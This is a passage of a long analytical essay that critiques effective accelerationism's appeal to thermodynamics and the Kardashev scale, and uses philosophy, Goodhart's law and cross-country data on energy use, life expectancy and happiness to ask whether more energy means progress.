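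Philosophers still dispute how strict the is-ought gap is. In a famous 1960 puzzle, Arthur Prior showed that "tea-drinking is common in England" logically entails that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot. The conclusion contains an "ought", but it gives nobody a reason to shoot anyone. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) acknowledges such disagreements and adopts the philosopher Daniel Singer's modest version of the gap, on which no valid argument leads from purely non-normative premises to a "relevantly normative" conclusion. Prior's puzzle is not a counterexample to this version because its conclusion is not relevantly normative.

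The founders could close the gap by adding the premise that people ought to promote whatever the universe favours. But they would have to defend that premise, and it is unattractive, because the universe produces many things that nobody wants more of, such as cancer and earthquakes. *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) discusses a similar proposal, that machines ought to have the values people actually have. Most people cheat a little, so the machines would cheat too, and most people do not want even other humans to behave that way.

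An accelerationist might answer that the premise covers only the large trend towards complexity and intelligence. Herbert Spencer, the Victorian philosopher who coined "survival of the fittest", held a similar view. He saw evolution as a general movement from the simple to the complex, and thought that more evolved conduct was better.

The biologist T. H. Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, disagreed. In his 1893 lecture "Evolution and Ethics" he accepted that moral feelings had evolved, but pointed out that the impulses of thieves and murderers had evolved too, so we cannot use their origin to decide which to encourage. He thought a society makes moral progress by resisting what he called the cosmic process. He later compared this to keeping a garden, where the gardener has to keep pulling up weeds that would otherwise crowd out the chosen plants.

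Huxley saw an obvious difficulty with this picture, which is that gardeners evolved too, so gardening is also part of the cosmic process. An accelerationist could use this to deny that ethics ever opposes nature. But then a law that limits a data centre is as much a part of nature as the data centre, and nobody can appeal to the cosmic process to choose between them.

### Moore's open question

G. E. Moore attacked Spencer on different grounds in *Principia Ethica* (1903). He argued that "good" does not mean "more evolved", because it is sensible to ask whether more evolved conduct is also good. If the two meant the same thing, the question would be as pointless as asking whether a bachelor is unmarried. Moore thought the same test would defeat any attempt to define goodness as a natural property. He accused Spencer of sliding between "more evolved" and "good", although he recognised that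 Spencer sometimes treated pleasure as the real standard and evolution as a route to it.

Moore named this mistake the naturalistic fallacy. Writers now often use the name for any step from "is" to "ought", but Vidal notes that Moore did not use it that way. Moore was writing about definitions, whereas Hume was writing about inferences from "is" to "ought".

Moore's argument has well-known weaknesses. William Frankena objected in 1939 that Moore assumed what he needed to prove, since defining "good" as some natural property is a mistake only if the definition is wrong. Later philosophers drew an analogy with scientific discoveries, such as the discovery that water is H₂O. People could once sensibly ask whether it was, because "water" and "H₂O" don't mean the same thing. Goodness might likewise turn out to be a natural property, even if the question still seems open.

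An accelerationist could propose that goodness is the capture of free energy, just as water turned out to be H₂O. But chemists identified water with H₂O because it explained the behaviour of what people already called water, and free energy fits badly with what people already call good. A forest fire releases an enormous amount of it, and a nurse sitting with a dying patient uses hardly any. Moore may not have refuted every definition of this kind, but this one still looks wrong.

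### If the outcome is inevitable

The founders put "will of the universe" in quotation marks and explain it as "leaning into" a thermodynamic bias, so they need not believe that the universe wants anything. But if the phrase only describes a tendency, it lacks the authority that the word "will" implies. People can have good reason to resist a tendency, as they do when they build walls beside a river that floods.

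Mother Jones describes e/acc's fans as believing that faster innovation is both morally good and inevitable. Campaigning on both grounds is awkward, because an inevitable outcome doesn't need a movement. If the outcome is uncertain, supporters need a better reason to pursue it than that it is likely.

Certainty does not always make effort pointless, because some outcomes are inevitable only because people will work for them. A party may be sure to win an election because its supporters are sure to vote, but they vote for it because they want it to win. Polls predicting its victory don't give a voter who dislikes the party a reason to support it. Accelerationists might also say that the outcome is fixed but its date is not, so people can still bring it about sooner. They would then have to show that sooner is better, which requires some view about what happens to people in the meantime.

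Older political movements had the same trouble. Mike Brock's Techdirt article *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* compares e/acc with the Marxist belief in an inevitable revolution, which he says sidelined debate about the means. The comparison is apt, though Brock's further claim that e/acc is fascist is much harder to support. Weber had made fun of a similar idea in his review of Ostwald. The historian L. M. Hartmann had proposed that people should act to further society's movement towards collective organisation. Weber replied that Hartmann ought then to admire Rockefeller and J. P. Morgan, who had done a great deal to bring this about, at least according to theories that treated big business as an early stage of socialism.

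Mother Jones also calls e/acc "outcome neutral", meaning its followers will accept whatever future technology brings. That is not quite fair to the founders, who say they want a greater and smarter civilisation, and who care whether it is conscious.

### Whether conscious minds would win

Consciousness is the founders' best link between energy and something people value. In the *Notes* they describe it as a "simple phase transition" that intelligence passes through at sufficient scale, much as water freezes when it gets cold enough. If they are right about this, and right that unconscious "zombie" intelligences will be outcompeted, a civilisation that captures more energy will become more intelligent, and that intelligence will be conscious. This argument is better than an appeal to the will of the universe because it includes a value most people already accept, that consciousness is good,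 and its other premises are factual claims.

But nobody has shown this to be true. The best evidence for the founders' view is that evolution produced conscious animals, which suggests that consciousness is useful, or at least comes with something useful. But machines may not need what worked for brains, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in 2004 that competition could even favour efficient minds with no inner life. There is no agreed test for consciousness in a machine, so nobody can yet test whether competition would favour conscious machines over unconscious ones.

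The founders' two claims are also hard to reconcile. If every sufficiently large intelligence becomes conscious, there will be no highly intelligent zombies to compete with. The contest matters only if intelligence can grow without consciousness, in which case the founders need to explain what advantage consciousness gives. Philosophers usually define a zombie as a being that behaves exactly like a conscious person but experiences nothing. Such a zombie could never lose, because it would do everything its conscious rival did. The founders presumably mean a machine that lacks some ability that comes with consciousness, but they do not say which ability.

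Even if conscious minds won the competition, they might not care about what humans care about. A cat is probably conscious, but it still kills mice. The winners might also be unhappy. If fear and pain made minds work harder, competition would favour minds that were often afraid and in pain. A galaxy full of them would contain a lot of consciousness but very little that anyone should want.

### Replacing humans

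Some of Verdon's defenders expect markets to prevent the worst outcome, because wiping out humanity would be a huge economic loss. This is true while people do most of the work and buying, but it would be less reassuring if machines did both. Horses were once essential to farming and transport, but their numbers collapsed after tractors and cars replaced them, while the economy kept growing.

The founders also reply that insisting on the human form at all is parochial. They write that if every species among our ancestors had feared "evolutionary forks from itself", human intelligence would never have emerged. *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, written by a supporter outside the founding group, quotes their passages on post-humanism and the will of the universe and adds, "I mostly agree".

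The reply is partly right. If a machine could feel joy or pain, it would be hard to justify disregarding its feelings just because it was made of silicon. Many of e/acc's fiercest opponents agree, and some would happily live as uploaded minds. They disagree with the founders about what happens to the people who are alive now.

The comparison with ancestral species does not help much there. Humans are glad that earlier apes gave rise to them, but humans are the ones who benefited, and any successor could say the same about whatever it replaced. The founders' other comparison, with the belief that the Earth is at the centre of the universe, is flawed because astronomers could show that belief to be false, whereas no observation could refute the wish for one's children to have a future.

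A person can also value machine minds without agreeing to be replaced by them. Parents may accept that every child matters equally and still refuse to exchange their own for another. The founders also argue in the same document that variety helps a civilisation adapt, which is a reason to keep humans around even when smarter minds exist.

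## The Kardashev scale as a measure of progress

An accelerationist can give up deriving values from physics and still argue that energy is the best available measure of progress. Verdon did so late in his December 2023 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, when Fridman asked what he thought of effective altruism. He said both movements want to do good but disagree about the "loss function", a machine-learning term for the quantity a model is trained to minimize.

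Verdon says effective altruists add up pleasure and subtract suffering. He thinks this leads them to worry about pain on shrimp farms, and that a person could score very well on this measure by scrolling TikTok forever, feeling good from minute to minute while their life decays. He is also dissatisfied with gross domestic product (GDP) because it depends on a currency whose value changes. He said energy is "very objective, and there's not many ways to game it".

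Verdon is right that energy, unlike money, cannot be printed. Economists correct GDP for inflation, but this requires judgements, such as how much better this year's phone is than last year's. The TikTok example supports his case less well, because phones and data centres run on electricity, so a world of endless scrolling would still use plenty of energy. Verdon would say that energy use would eventually fall because people who did nothing but scroll would stop producing, but until then his measure would not show the problem.

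Fridman asked whether people should be wary of the "tyranny of an equation". Verdon answered that thermodynamics, like gravity, holds whether people like it or not. But the fact that people can't escape the laws of thermodynamics is no reason to measure progress by energy use.

### Types of civilisation

The scale comes from the search for extraterrestrial life. In 1964 the Soviet astrophysicist Nikolai Kardashev, while estimating how much power another civilisation could put into a radio transmitter, sorted civilisations into three types by their power use. Type I uses about 4 × 10¹² watts, his figure for humanity at the time. Type II uses 4 × 10²⁶ watts, the output of the Sun, and Type III uses 4 × 10³⁷ watts, the output of a galaxy.

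Ćirković (2016), in *Kardashev's Classification at 50+*, points out that Kardashev offered the scale as a practical guide for searching for extraterrestrial civilisations, not as a deep theory of intelligent life. Counting every watt alike makes sense for that purpose, because astronomers can detect a civilisation's waste heat just as easily whether or not it uses its energy wisely.

In 1973 the astronomer Carl Sagan suggested decimal steps, with Type 1.0 at 10¹⁶ watts and each further tenth standing for ten times as much power. This gives the formula:

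K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

Here P is a civilisation's power in watts. *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (Gurses, 2026) gives the world's energy supply in 2025 as 600.3 exajoules, an average of 1.9 × 10¹³ watts. Rounding this to 2 × 10¹³ gives a logarithm of 13.3, so K is 0.73.

Because the scale is logarithmic, doubling energy use adds only about 0.03 (log₁₀(2)/10) to a civilization's rating. Humanity would move from 0.73 to 0.76 whether the extra energy brought electricity to poor villages or heated empty warehouses.

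Humanity would need about 500 times its present power to reach Type 1.0. *Kardashev's Conundrum* (Gurovich, 2026) found that energy use grew by about 2% a year from 1965 to 2024. At that rate, reaching Type 1.0 would take ln(500)/ln(1.02), or a little over 310 years. The paper also found that a straight line fits the data just as well. If energy use keeps rising by the same amount each year, about 0.24 trillion watts, reaching Type 1.0 would take some 41,000 years.

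Verdon defines Type I differently, as a civilisation that produces as much power as all the sunlight reaching the Earth. That is about 1.74 × 10¹⁷ watts, or 1.12 on Sagan's scale, and humanity would take roughly 460 years to reach it if power use grew 2% annually. By Kardashev's definition, humanity passed Type I decades ago. People who talk about reaching Type I can therefore mean amounts of power that differ by a factor of more than 40,000.

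Even today's figure depends on a convention about which energy to count. Suppose a coal plant burns 100 units of coal to make 40 units of electricity, and a wind farm replaces it. Statisticians who count the wind farm's physical output will say that energy use has fallen from 100 to 40. Others count the coal that would have made the same electricity, and they will report no change.

### The same service for less energy

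An LED bulb of about 9 watts gives as much light as a 60-watt incandescent bulb. A household that switches to LEDs gets the same light with 85% less energy, yet its contribution to K goes down.

Heating a house shows more clearly what different measures capture. Suppose a gas boiler turns 90% of the energy in its fuel into heat, while a heat pump, which moves heat indoors from the outside air, delivers three units of heat for each unit of electricity. Gurses estimates that each unit of electricity people received in 2025 took 2.3 units of primary energy, meaning the energy in fuels and other sources before conversion. Suppose also that insulation halves the heat the house needs.

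| House | Primary energy used | Heat delivered | Temperature indoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas boiler | 10 | 9 | 20°C |
| Heat pump | 6.9 | 9 | 20°C |
| Heat pump and insulation | 3.5 | 4.5 | 20°C |

The family in the third house is exactly as warm as the family in the first, on about a third of the energy.

Computing is a much more extreme case. Gurses calculates that the energy needed for one logic operation has fallen by a factor of about 500 billion (11.7 orders of magnitude) since 1950. Data centres now use 0.7% of the world's energy supply. Doing their work with 1950s technology would need, very roughly, 6 × 10²² watts, hundreds of thousands of times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. A civilisation that used that much power would have a K of about 1.7, almost a full type above ours, but would do no more computing than we do.

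More computing does not always produce more useful results, either. Bitcoin miners run machines that guess numbers, and the first to guess correctly adds the next batch of transactions and collects a reward. The software adjusts the difficulty to keep correct guesses about ten minutes apart. If the miners double their machines and electricity, guessing becomes twice as hard and payments go through no faster. The extra guessing isn't all waste, because it makes the network harder to attack. But Gurovich is right that wasteful and sophisticated uses of the same power rank equally on Kardashev's scale.

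The Kardashev scale ranks civilisations by how much energy they use, so it counts peaceful and violent uses alike. A factory that switches from making refrigerators to making artillery shells may burn as much fuel as before, and rebuilding what the shells destroy takes more energy. Works in Progress' *Making energy too cheap to meter*, an essay in favour of abundant energy, acknowledges that power in the hands of individuals saves them work, such as washing clothes by hand, but also lets them do more damage.

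### Goodhart's law

These gaps between energy use and benefit matter more when energy use becomes a goal. As *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts, the economist Charles Goodhart noticed that statistical patterns in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later generalised the point. Goodhart's law is now the observation that a proxy tends to stop tracking what it stood for once it is made a target.

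If a government paid each region for every kilowatt-hour it used, officials would have no reason to replace old light bulbs, and some would heat empty buildings. The regions' energy use would be hard to falsify, but they could easily raise it by wasting energy.

A proxy can also fail without deliberate gaming. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant that includes three other kinds of failure, and energy use as a proxy for progress is vulnerable to all three.

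The simplest problem with measuring progress by energy use is that the two never matched perfectly. If two towns are equally comfortable but one has draughty houses, the draughty town will use more energy and so appear more advanced. Another problem is mistaking an effect of wealth for its cause. Rich families heat more rooms because they are rich, but heating more rooms will not make a poor family rich.

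A proxy may work well within the range people have experienced and fail far outside it. Of the ways a proxy can fail, this one matters most for a movement with cosmic ambitions. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that it is hard to anticipate, because nothing looks wrong while people optimize for the proxy only weakly.

Climbing the Kardashev scale could warm the Earth through waste heat. Humanity's power use is still tiny compared with the sunlight the Earth absorbs, but at 10¹⁶ watts it would equal about 20 watts per square metre of the planet's surface, roughly a twelfth of that sunlight. If that power came from nuclear reactors on the ground, the Earth would have to warm by about 5°C to shed the extra heat, before counting any changes in cloud or ice. Solar panels would add much less, since most of the sunlight they catch would have become heat anyway, and an accelerationist may want to move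 industry into space. But the founders' blog post *What the F\* is e/acc?*, which Fridman read out, says that climbing the scale in the short term "almost certainly means nuclear fission".

Goodhart's law affects some proxies more than others. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses a simple model, M = G + ξ, in which M is the measure, G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy between them. If the discrepancies follow a normal distribution, where extreme values are very rare, the law is weak. If enormous discrepancies are more common than enormous successes, the highest scores come mostly from the discrepancies, and pushing M further can harm G. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, showed that this can also happen when the goal and the discrepancy depend on each other.

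Energy use may be a poor measure of progress because it counts waste as well as benefit. Suppose one society puts 10 units of energy to good use and wastes 2, while another puts 6 to good use and wastes 30. The second ranks higher on the Kardashev scale because it uses 36 units to the first's 12, even though it gets less benefit. Waste can dominate the total because a family wants only so much heat, while there is hardly any limit to how much energy people can waste.

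An accelerationist can reasonably reply that energy costs money. People rarely pay to heat an empty warehouse, so most energy use in a market serves somebody's purpose. This is probably why energy use works as a rough proxy for progress. But this argument relies on the price to prevent waste, and the price stops doing so when a government subsidises energy or uses it to make weapons. It also does not restrain anyone who wants to climb the Kardashev scale for its own sake.

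Some people do now give the scale as a reason for building things. In January 2026 Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX applied to the US communications regulator, the FCC, to launch up to a million satellites as data centres in orbit. The FCC's notice, *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), quotes the company calling this a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization". If each satellite generated 100 kilowatts, the fleet would raise K by about 0.0002. SpaceX also said that AI is creating an enormous demand for data (Fortune, 2026). That is a much better reason, because it refers to something people might want.

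*What is the Kardashev scale, and can we climb it?*, an astronomy column in Scientific American, mentions Musk's enthusiasm for the scale but objects that it is only a crude guide to how a civilisation might grow. The column also criticises the scale for leaving out art, society and people's understanding of themselves.

### Which quantity the movement needs

The Kardashev scale measures a civilization's total energy use, which rises with population even if nobody is better off. A world of ten billion people using 500 watts each would rank higher than a richer world of one billion people using 4,000 watts each, because its total use is greater.

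Energy use per person avoids this problem, though an average doesn't show who gets the energy. According to a glossary from the University of Copenhagen, people who equate energy with advancement have rarely asked "for whom, at what cost". The American anthropologist Leslie White, whose 1943 theory the glossary criticises, thought culture advances when people harness more energy per head, but also when they use it more efficiently, so an LED bulb could count as progress.

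Useful work is the energy left after conversion losses, such as the delivered heat listed in the table. It is closer to what people want, but insulation reduces the amount needed without making anyone colder. People ultimately want services, such as a warm room, light to read by or a trip to see their parents.

For their claim to be about better lives, the founders need to count the services that energy provides, such as heating and transport. The "utility" they ask for in the *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* only makes sense if the energy does something for someone, and their blog post lists increasing human flourishing as a separate goal from climbing the Kardashev scale. But Verdon's claim of objectivity applies best to total energy. A warm room and a journey have no natural common unit, so anyone who measures services has to decide how much each is worth, which is the kind of judgement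 he hoped to avoid.

### When savings lead to more use

Accelerationists can reply that efficiency rarely reduces energy use for long, because people use the energy they save to do more. Economists call this the rebound effect. In 1865 William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's coal consumption, because they made steam power worth using in more places.

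Suppose someone drives 1,000 kilometres a month on 100 litres of petrol, then buys a car that needs half as much fuel. If they drive the same distance, they save 50 litres. If they drive 1,300 kilometres because driving is now cheaper, they use 65 litres and save only 35, so they lose 30% of the expected saving to the rebound.

In this example the driver travels 30% further while using 35% less energy, so the proxy moves in the wrong direction. It would rise only if the rebound exceeded 100%, as happened in computing, where people found so many uses for cheap calculation that total energy use grew enormously. This is unlikely to happen with heating, since a family that insulates its house does not then want it uncomfortably hot.

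World energy use has kept growing through six decades of more efficient machines, so accelerationists need not fear that efficiency will soon lower humanity's Kardashev rating, K. But the growth also reflects larger populations and higher incomes, and it does not show that the energy use itself was the benefit. A driver who travels 300 kilometres benefits from the journey, and would be better off if it took less petrol.

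### Other measures

Every rival measure has faults too. GDP includes weapons production and leaves out a parent's care for a child. Happiness surveys depend on how people interpret the questions. Centauri Dreams' *How Far Can Civilization Go?* (2021) makes a modest case for energy, arguing that nobody can measure or forecast progress in art or government, whereas energy use is measurable and has risen for centuries. *Thermodynamics approach to near future of civilization* (2021) adds that all human activity requires energy, and that there is no workable theory for measuring civilisation by information instead.

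These are good reasons to include energy in a description of a civilisation, especially of what it can do, but weaker reasons to make it the measure of progress. Oxygen is also necessary for all human activity, and nobody thinks people live better the more of it they consume.

The share of children who die before their fifth birthday is also an objective measure, like energy use, because it is based on a count of real events. A government can falsify either figure, but it is much harder to improve the true child mortality rate without doing some good. The rate misses a great deal, including everything that happens to adults, so it makes sense to use it alongside other measures.

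Gurovich's own replacement for Kardashev's measure shows that a measure can be hard to game and still be a poor guide to how much life has improved. It divides the world's energy production by the number of guesses Bitcoin miners make each second, partly because the record of those guesses is public and "unforgeable". The resulting figure changed by about fourteen orders of magnitude between 2009 and 2024, almost entirely because miners bought more and faster machines, and life did not improve by anything close to that amount.

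## Energy use and well-being in data from many countries

Energy use is a rough proxy for progress, but it can still be useful if people's lives reliably improve as their societies use more of it. Researchers have compared energy use and well-being in most of the world's countries. More energy use goes with much better lives in poor countries but with little further gain in rich ones. Researchers call the point where the gains run out saturation.

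Studies of energy use and well-being usually measure energy in gigajoules (GJ) per person per year. One gigajoule is roughly the energy in 30 litres of petrol. In 2018 the average person in the world used 79 GJ and the average American 284 GJ. These figures cover primary energy (before conversion losses) and include factories and offices as well as homes.

### Where the gains level off

In 2022 Rob Jackson, an earth scientist at Stanford University, and his colleagues compared energy use in 140 countries between 1971 and 2018 with nine measures of well-being, including life expectancy, infant mortality, happiness and air quality. According to Stanford University's *Stanford study finds high energy use provides little benefit for health* (2022), most measures improved steeply at first and then peaked between 10 and 75 gigajoules (GJ) per person. But air quality kept improving up to 125 GJ,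 which Jackson explains by saying that countries tend to clean up their air only after they have become rich.

The researchers fitted their curve along the top of the data instead of through the middle, so it shows the best that countries have managed with a given amount of energy. Suppose two countries each use 60 GJ per person, but people live to 78 in the first and 65 in the second. The curve follows the first country, and the researchers treat the 13-year gap as a "performance deficit" that the second might make up without using more energy. They combined the nine measures in two ways, and the curve reaches 95% of its maximum at 58 GJ with one method and 74 GJ with the other, according to a figure caption in *Study finds high energy use provides little benefit for health and well-being* (Garthwaite, 2022).

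The study therefore shows what is possible on about 75 GJ, which is less than the world already uses on average. It does not show that a rich country could cut down to that level without loss, although Stanford's release suggests that the United States and Canada could scale back without harm. Someone in an American suburb who drives 50 kilometres to work would suffer if petrol ran short, even if people in a more compact town live just as well on much less.

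Some of the measures also have to level off because they have a maximum. No country can supply electricity to more than 100% of its people, and happiness surveys typically use a scale that stops at ten. An accelerationist can fairly object that such measures would flatten even if energy kept improving people's lives in other ways. The objection applies less to life expectancy, which has no fixed maximum.

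Other estimates of the saturation point are higher. *Max Power*, an article on energy justice, uses the human development index, which combines life expectancy, schooling and income on a scale from 0 to 1. The index rises from about 0.3 to 0.8 as energy use increases to 100 GJ per person, and gains little beyond 110 GJ. Countries that use 300 GJ or more per person score about 0.9, a small gain of about 0.1 over those that use 100 GJ.

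### Why a snapshot can mislead

In any single year, people in countries that use more energy tend to live longer. Steinberger, Lamb and Sakai (2020), in *Your money or your life?*, asked how much of the rise in life expectancy over time came with growth in energy use. In the 70 countries they studied, home to 80% of the world's population, average life expectancy rose by almost 14 years between 1971 and 2014. Growth in primary energy use accounted for 26% of that gain, or between three and four years.

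Energy use can be strongly linked to life expectancy across countries in every year and still explain little of the change in life expectancy over time. In a hypothetical example, three countries each double their energy use, and life expectancy rises by 14 years in each.

| Country | GJ per person, 1971 | Life expectancy, 1971 | GJ per person, 2014 | Life expectancy, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
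| A | 10 | 52 | 20 | 66 |
| B | 40 | 60 | 80 | 74 |
| C | 160 | 68 | 320 | 82 |

In both years, a country that uses twice as much energy as another has a life expectancy exactly four years higher, so the correlation within each year is perfect. Between 1971 and 2014, though, each country only doubled its energy use, which accounts for four of the 14 years of life expectancy it gained. The other ten came from something that helped people at every level of energy use. A country using 20 GJ would have had a life expectancy of 56 in 1971 and 66 in 2014. Vaccines and clean water can have this effect without using much energy.

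Steinberger and colleagues did the same calculation with real data. They fitted a straight line, y = a + bx, to the countries in 1971 and another in 2014, where y is life expectancy and x is the logarithm of energy use. The average change in life expectancy then splits into two parts:

Δy = (Δa + Δb · x̄) + b̄ · Δx

Δ means the change between the two years, and a bar means the average over both years. The part in brackets is the gain that countries would have made with no change in their energy use. The last part is the gain that goes with using more energy, which is 4 in the invented example.

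Steinberger and colleagues repeated the calculation for other things that might lengthen lives.

| Growth in | Share of the gain in life expectancy | Years, out of about 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity used at home | 60% | 8.4 |
| Income, by what it buys at home | 53% | 7.4 |
| Food supply | 45% | 6.3 |
| Income, at market exchange rates | 29% | 4.1 |
| Primary energy | 26% | 3.6 |
| Carbon emissions | 22% | 3.1 |

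The shares add up to far more than 100% because the researchers tested each item separately and the items overlap. For example, a family that earns more also eats better and buys a fridge.

Household electricity use was much more closely linked to longer life expectancy than primary energy use was, partly because power stations waste so much energy. A researcher quoted in Carbon Brief's *Fossil fuel use not closely linked to longer life expectancy, study suggests* said that the average fossil-fuelled power station loses almost two-thirds of the energy in its fuel.

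The method's inventors accept that a strong link over time cannot prove that energy lengthens lives, but they write that a weak link can disprove it. That goes too far, because something else may have hidden the benefit. For instance, AIDS shortened lives across southern Africa in the 1990s, whatever was happening to energy use there.

Countries also benefit from one another's inventions. If a vaccine developed in a country that uses a lot of energy saves children in a poorer country whose energy use has not grown, the method counts those lives as a gain that needed no extra energy. The 26% may therefore understate what energy contributed to the world as a whole. The size of any understatement depends on whether the inventing country needed all of its energy to produce the vaccine, or only enough to run universities and laboratories.

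### How much energy a decent life takes

Researchers can list what people need and add up the energy required to provide it, instead of looking at what countries use now. *Providing decent living with minimum energy* (Millward-Hopkins, Steinberger and colleagues, 2020) did this for 119 countries. It counted final energy, the energy that reaches users as electricity or fuel, so its figures are lower than primary energy figures for the same way of living.

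Their list includes 15 square metres of living space per person, a comfortable indoor temperature all year, a fridge-freezer and a laptop for each household of four, hospitals, schools, and between 5,000 and 15,000 kilometres of travel a year. They multiplied the amount of each item by the energy needed per unit. For example, they allowed each person 20 litres of hot water a day. Heating a litre takes between 96 and 220 kilojoules, depending on the climate, so the total is between 0.7 and 1.6 gigajoules a year.

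The total was between 13 and 18.4 GJ per person, depending on the country. A world of about ten billion people in 2050 could live this way on over 60% less final energy than people use today. These figures assume the most efficient technology everywhere, including the replacement of every house on Earth. With less advanced technology and somewhat more generous allowances, the total rises to about 40 GJ per person. The researchers admit that they "entirely avoided the most difficult question" of how the world would get there.

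A later study of one rich country, Switzerland, supports the general result but shows how much energy needs depend on technology. Millward-Hopkins, Fisch-Romito and colleagues (2025), in *Energy requirements for securing wellbeing in Switzerland and the space for affluence*, estimated that a decent life there took about 37 GJ in 2020, more than twice the global figure for 2050. Their estimate was based on the technology the Swiss had at the time and included things that earlier models had left out, such as furniture, public buildings and government administration. They expect the requirement to fall to 19.5 GJ by 2050 with better heating and electric cars.

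*Future Energy and Material Scenarios Based on Decent Living Standards* (2026) mapped 96 studies that use this kind of list. It concludes that meeting everyone's basic needs would take much less energy than people already use on consumption above that standard. Research by Kikstra and colleagues, described in IIASA's *Ending poverty without compromising climate goals*, found that decent living for all is also compatible with climate targets if governments cut emissions quickly.

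These figures are minimums, and no existing society has everyone living exactly at the minimum. If nine people in ten used 15 GJ and the tenth used 150 GJ, the average would be 28.5 GJ, nearly double the minimum. *Inequality can double the energy required to secure universal decent living* makes this point in its title. Most people would also want more than 15 square metres each if they could afford it. An accelerationist who wants people to flourish can accept the whole calculation and argue that it describes only the starting point for flourishing.

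### Britain and Canada

The average person in Britain uses 37% as much energy as the average American, according to *Synthetic biology for sustainable abundance*, a 2026 article that argues for abundance. Canadians use about 3.5 times as much as the British, the widest gap between any two members of the G7 group of rich democracies. Yet life expectancy is about 81 years in Britain and about 82 in Canada.

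Canada's cold winters and long distances explain part of the gap. Canada also uses a lot of energy to produce oil and metals for export, while Britain imports many of the goods its people buy. In the Swiss study, final energy use was nearly 90 GJ per person within Switzerland's borders, but 147 GJ including the energy that went into imported goods. If imports raised Britain's figure in the same proportion, it would go from 37 units to about 60. Canada's would still be more than twice as high, though the gap would narrow further if the energy used to make Canada's exports were left out.

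A family in Winnipeg needs far more heating than a family in London, and Canadians' higher energy use does not mean they are wasting energy. But the extra energy only keeps the Winnipeg family about as warm as the London family, so it is not a sign that Canada is a more advanced country.

Americans use 2.7 times as much energy per person as the British and live about two years less. Visualizing Energy's *Does more energy use lead to greater life satisfaction?* ranks the United States among the top ten countries for income per person but 40th for life expectancy. Energy use probably doesn't explain the gap, since drug overdoses, shootings and road deaths all shorten American lives. But the comparison does show that high energy use doesn't guarantee high life expectancy.

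### Poor countries

The abundance article asks readers whether they would rather live in one of these rich countries or in Afghanistan, Somalia or South Sudan. Differences among rich countries can distract from the much larger gap between rich and poor ones. A clinic without electricity cannot keep vaccines cold, and a family without gas or electricity may have to cook over a smoky fire. Stanford University links household smoke to 3.5 million early deaths a year.

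Critics of e/acc should find this easy to accept. In 2011, about 100 of 119 countries used more energy than the minimum that Millward-Hopkins and colleagues estimated people need for a decent life. Every country below that minimum had an income of less than $6,000 per person. More energy would enormously improve the lives of people in those countries, and the data would support a movement that campaigned to bring it to them.

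Energy and income also rise together. *Scaling the human niche* (2025) reports a hundredfold difference in energy use per person between countries, and an even larger one in income, from $384 in Burundi to $160,000 in Monaco. A country that uses twice as much energy per person as another tends to have more than twice the income. The article concludes that improvements in well-being "necessarily require" more energy, though with diminishing returns. "Necessarily" looks too strong for life expectancy, since growth in primary energy accounted for only about a quarter of the gain after 1971. But even Steinberger and colleagues, who are much more sceptical about energy, found that growth in primary energy accounted for 90% of growth in income at market exchange rates.

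However, growth in income does not always meet people's needs. *Socio-economic conditions for meeting human needs at low energy use* found that countries whose economies grew faster or relied more on extracting natural resources met fewer of their people's needs and required more energy to do it. This too is only a correlation, and poor countries often grow quickly because they are catching up.

### Income and happiness

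It would matter less that health stops improving at high levels of energy use if energy raised incomes and higher incomes always made people happier. Economists have debated the link between income and happiness since 1974, when Richard Easterlin observed that richer people were happier than poorer people in the same country, but that countries did not seem to become happier as they grew richer. In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton found that Americans' day-to-day mood stopped improving above a household income of about $75,000, although their ratings of their lives kept rising with income.

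In 2013 Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers looked for such a ceiling, both between and within countries, and found none. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth used a phone app to ask more than 33,000 employed Americans at random moments how they felt, and their mood kept improving with income well beyond $75,000. He and Kahneman then re-examined the data, with Barbara Mellers as a neutral third party. In 2023 they reported a plateau, at around $100,000, only among the least happy fifth of people.

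This is good evidence for the accelerationist side, but happiness rose by about the same amount each time income doubled. Going from $25,000 to $50,000 therefore added about as much happiness as going from $200,000 to $400,000. An extra $1,000 does roughly eight times as much for someone who earns $25,000 as for someone who earns $200,000. There is no ceiling, but each equal gain in happiness required twice as much extra income as the one before. Surveys taken at one time also don't show that a person will become happier by getting richer, for the same reason that snapshots of energy and life expectancy mislead.

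Income can also rise without energy use rising. Energy use per person in the United States has fallen slightly since the late 1970s, while income per person, after inflation, has roughly doubled. This is partly because factories moved abroad, so their energy use is now counted in other countries. But *Mapping global income and basic residential energy inequality*, which covers 186 countries from 1990 to 2023, finds that household energy use also levels off at high incomes. It rises by about 7% when income rises by 10%, until income reaches about $70,000 per person. Household energy does not include flights or the electricity that data centres use, so total energy use may keep rising.

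### New uses of energy

Accelerationists have a stronger reply: saturation reflects what people use energy for today. A study of lamp oil in 1850 could have found that families with plenty of it gained nothing from more, but it would not have accounted for later uses of energy such as refrigerators, air conditioning and hospital scanners. If AI leads to cures for diseases that now kill people in rich countries, well-being could start to rise with energy use again.

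Past data cannot rule out this reply, but researchers can check its predictions. If new uses of energy were raising well-being in the countries that use the most, life expectancy should rise faster in countries that use 300 GJ per person than in countries that use 100 GJ. The main change so far has been that countries tend to reach good social outcomes with less energy than before, according to Millward-Hopkins and colleagues' review of earlier work. They also report that the gains from using more become negligible above 100 to 150 GJ of primary energy.

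An accelerationist could answer that new technology spreads too quickly for a gap to open. A drug that researchers discover using an energy-intensive AI system would soon save lives in countries that use little energy. This is plausible, but it changes the claim, because the benefit would then come from the energy used in research and would give no reason to want everyone to use more. Researchers could test this new claim by tracing how much energy, including for computing, went into particular medical advances and asking whether a lower-energy society could have made them.

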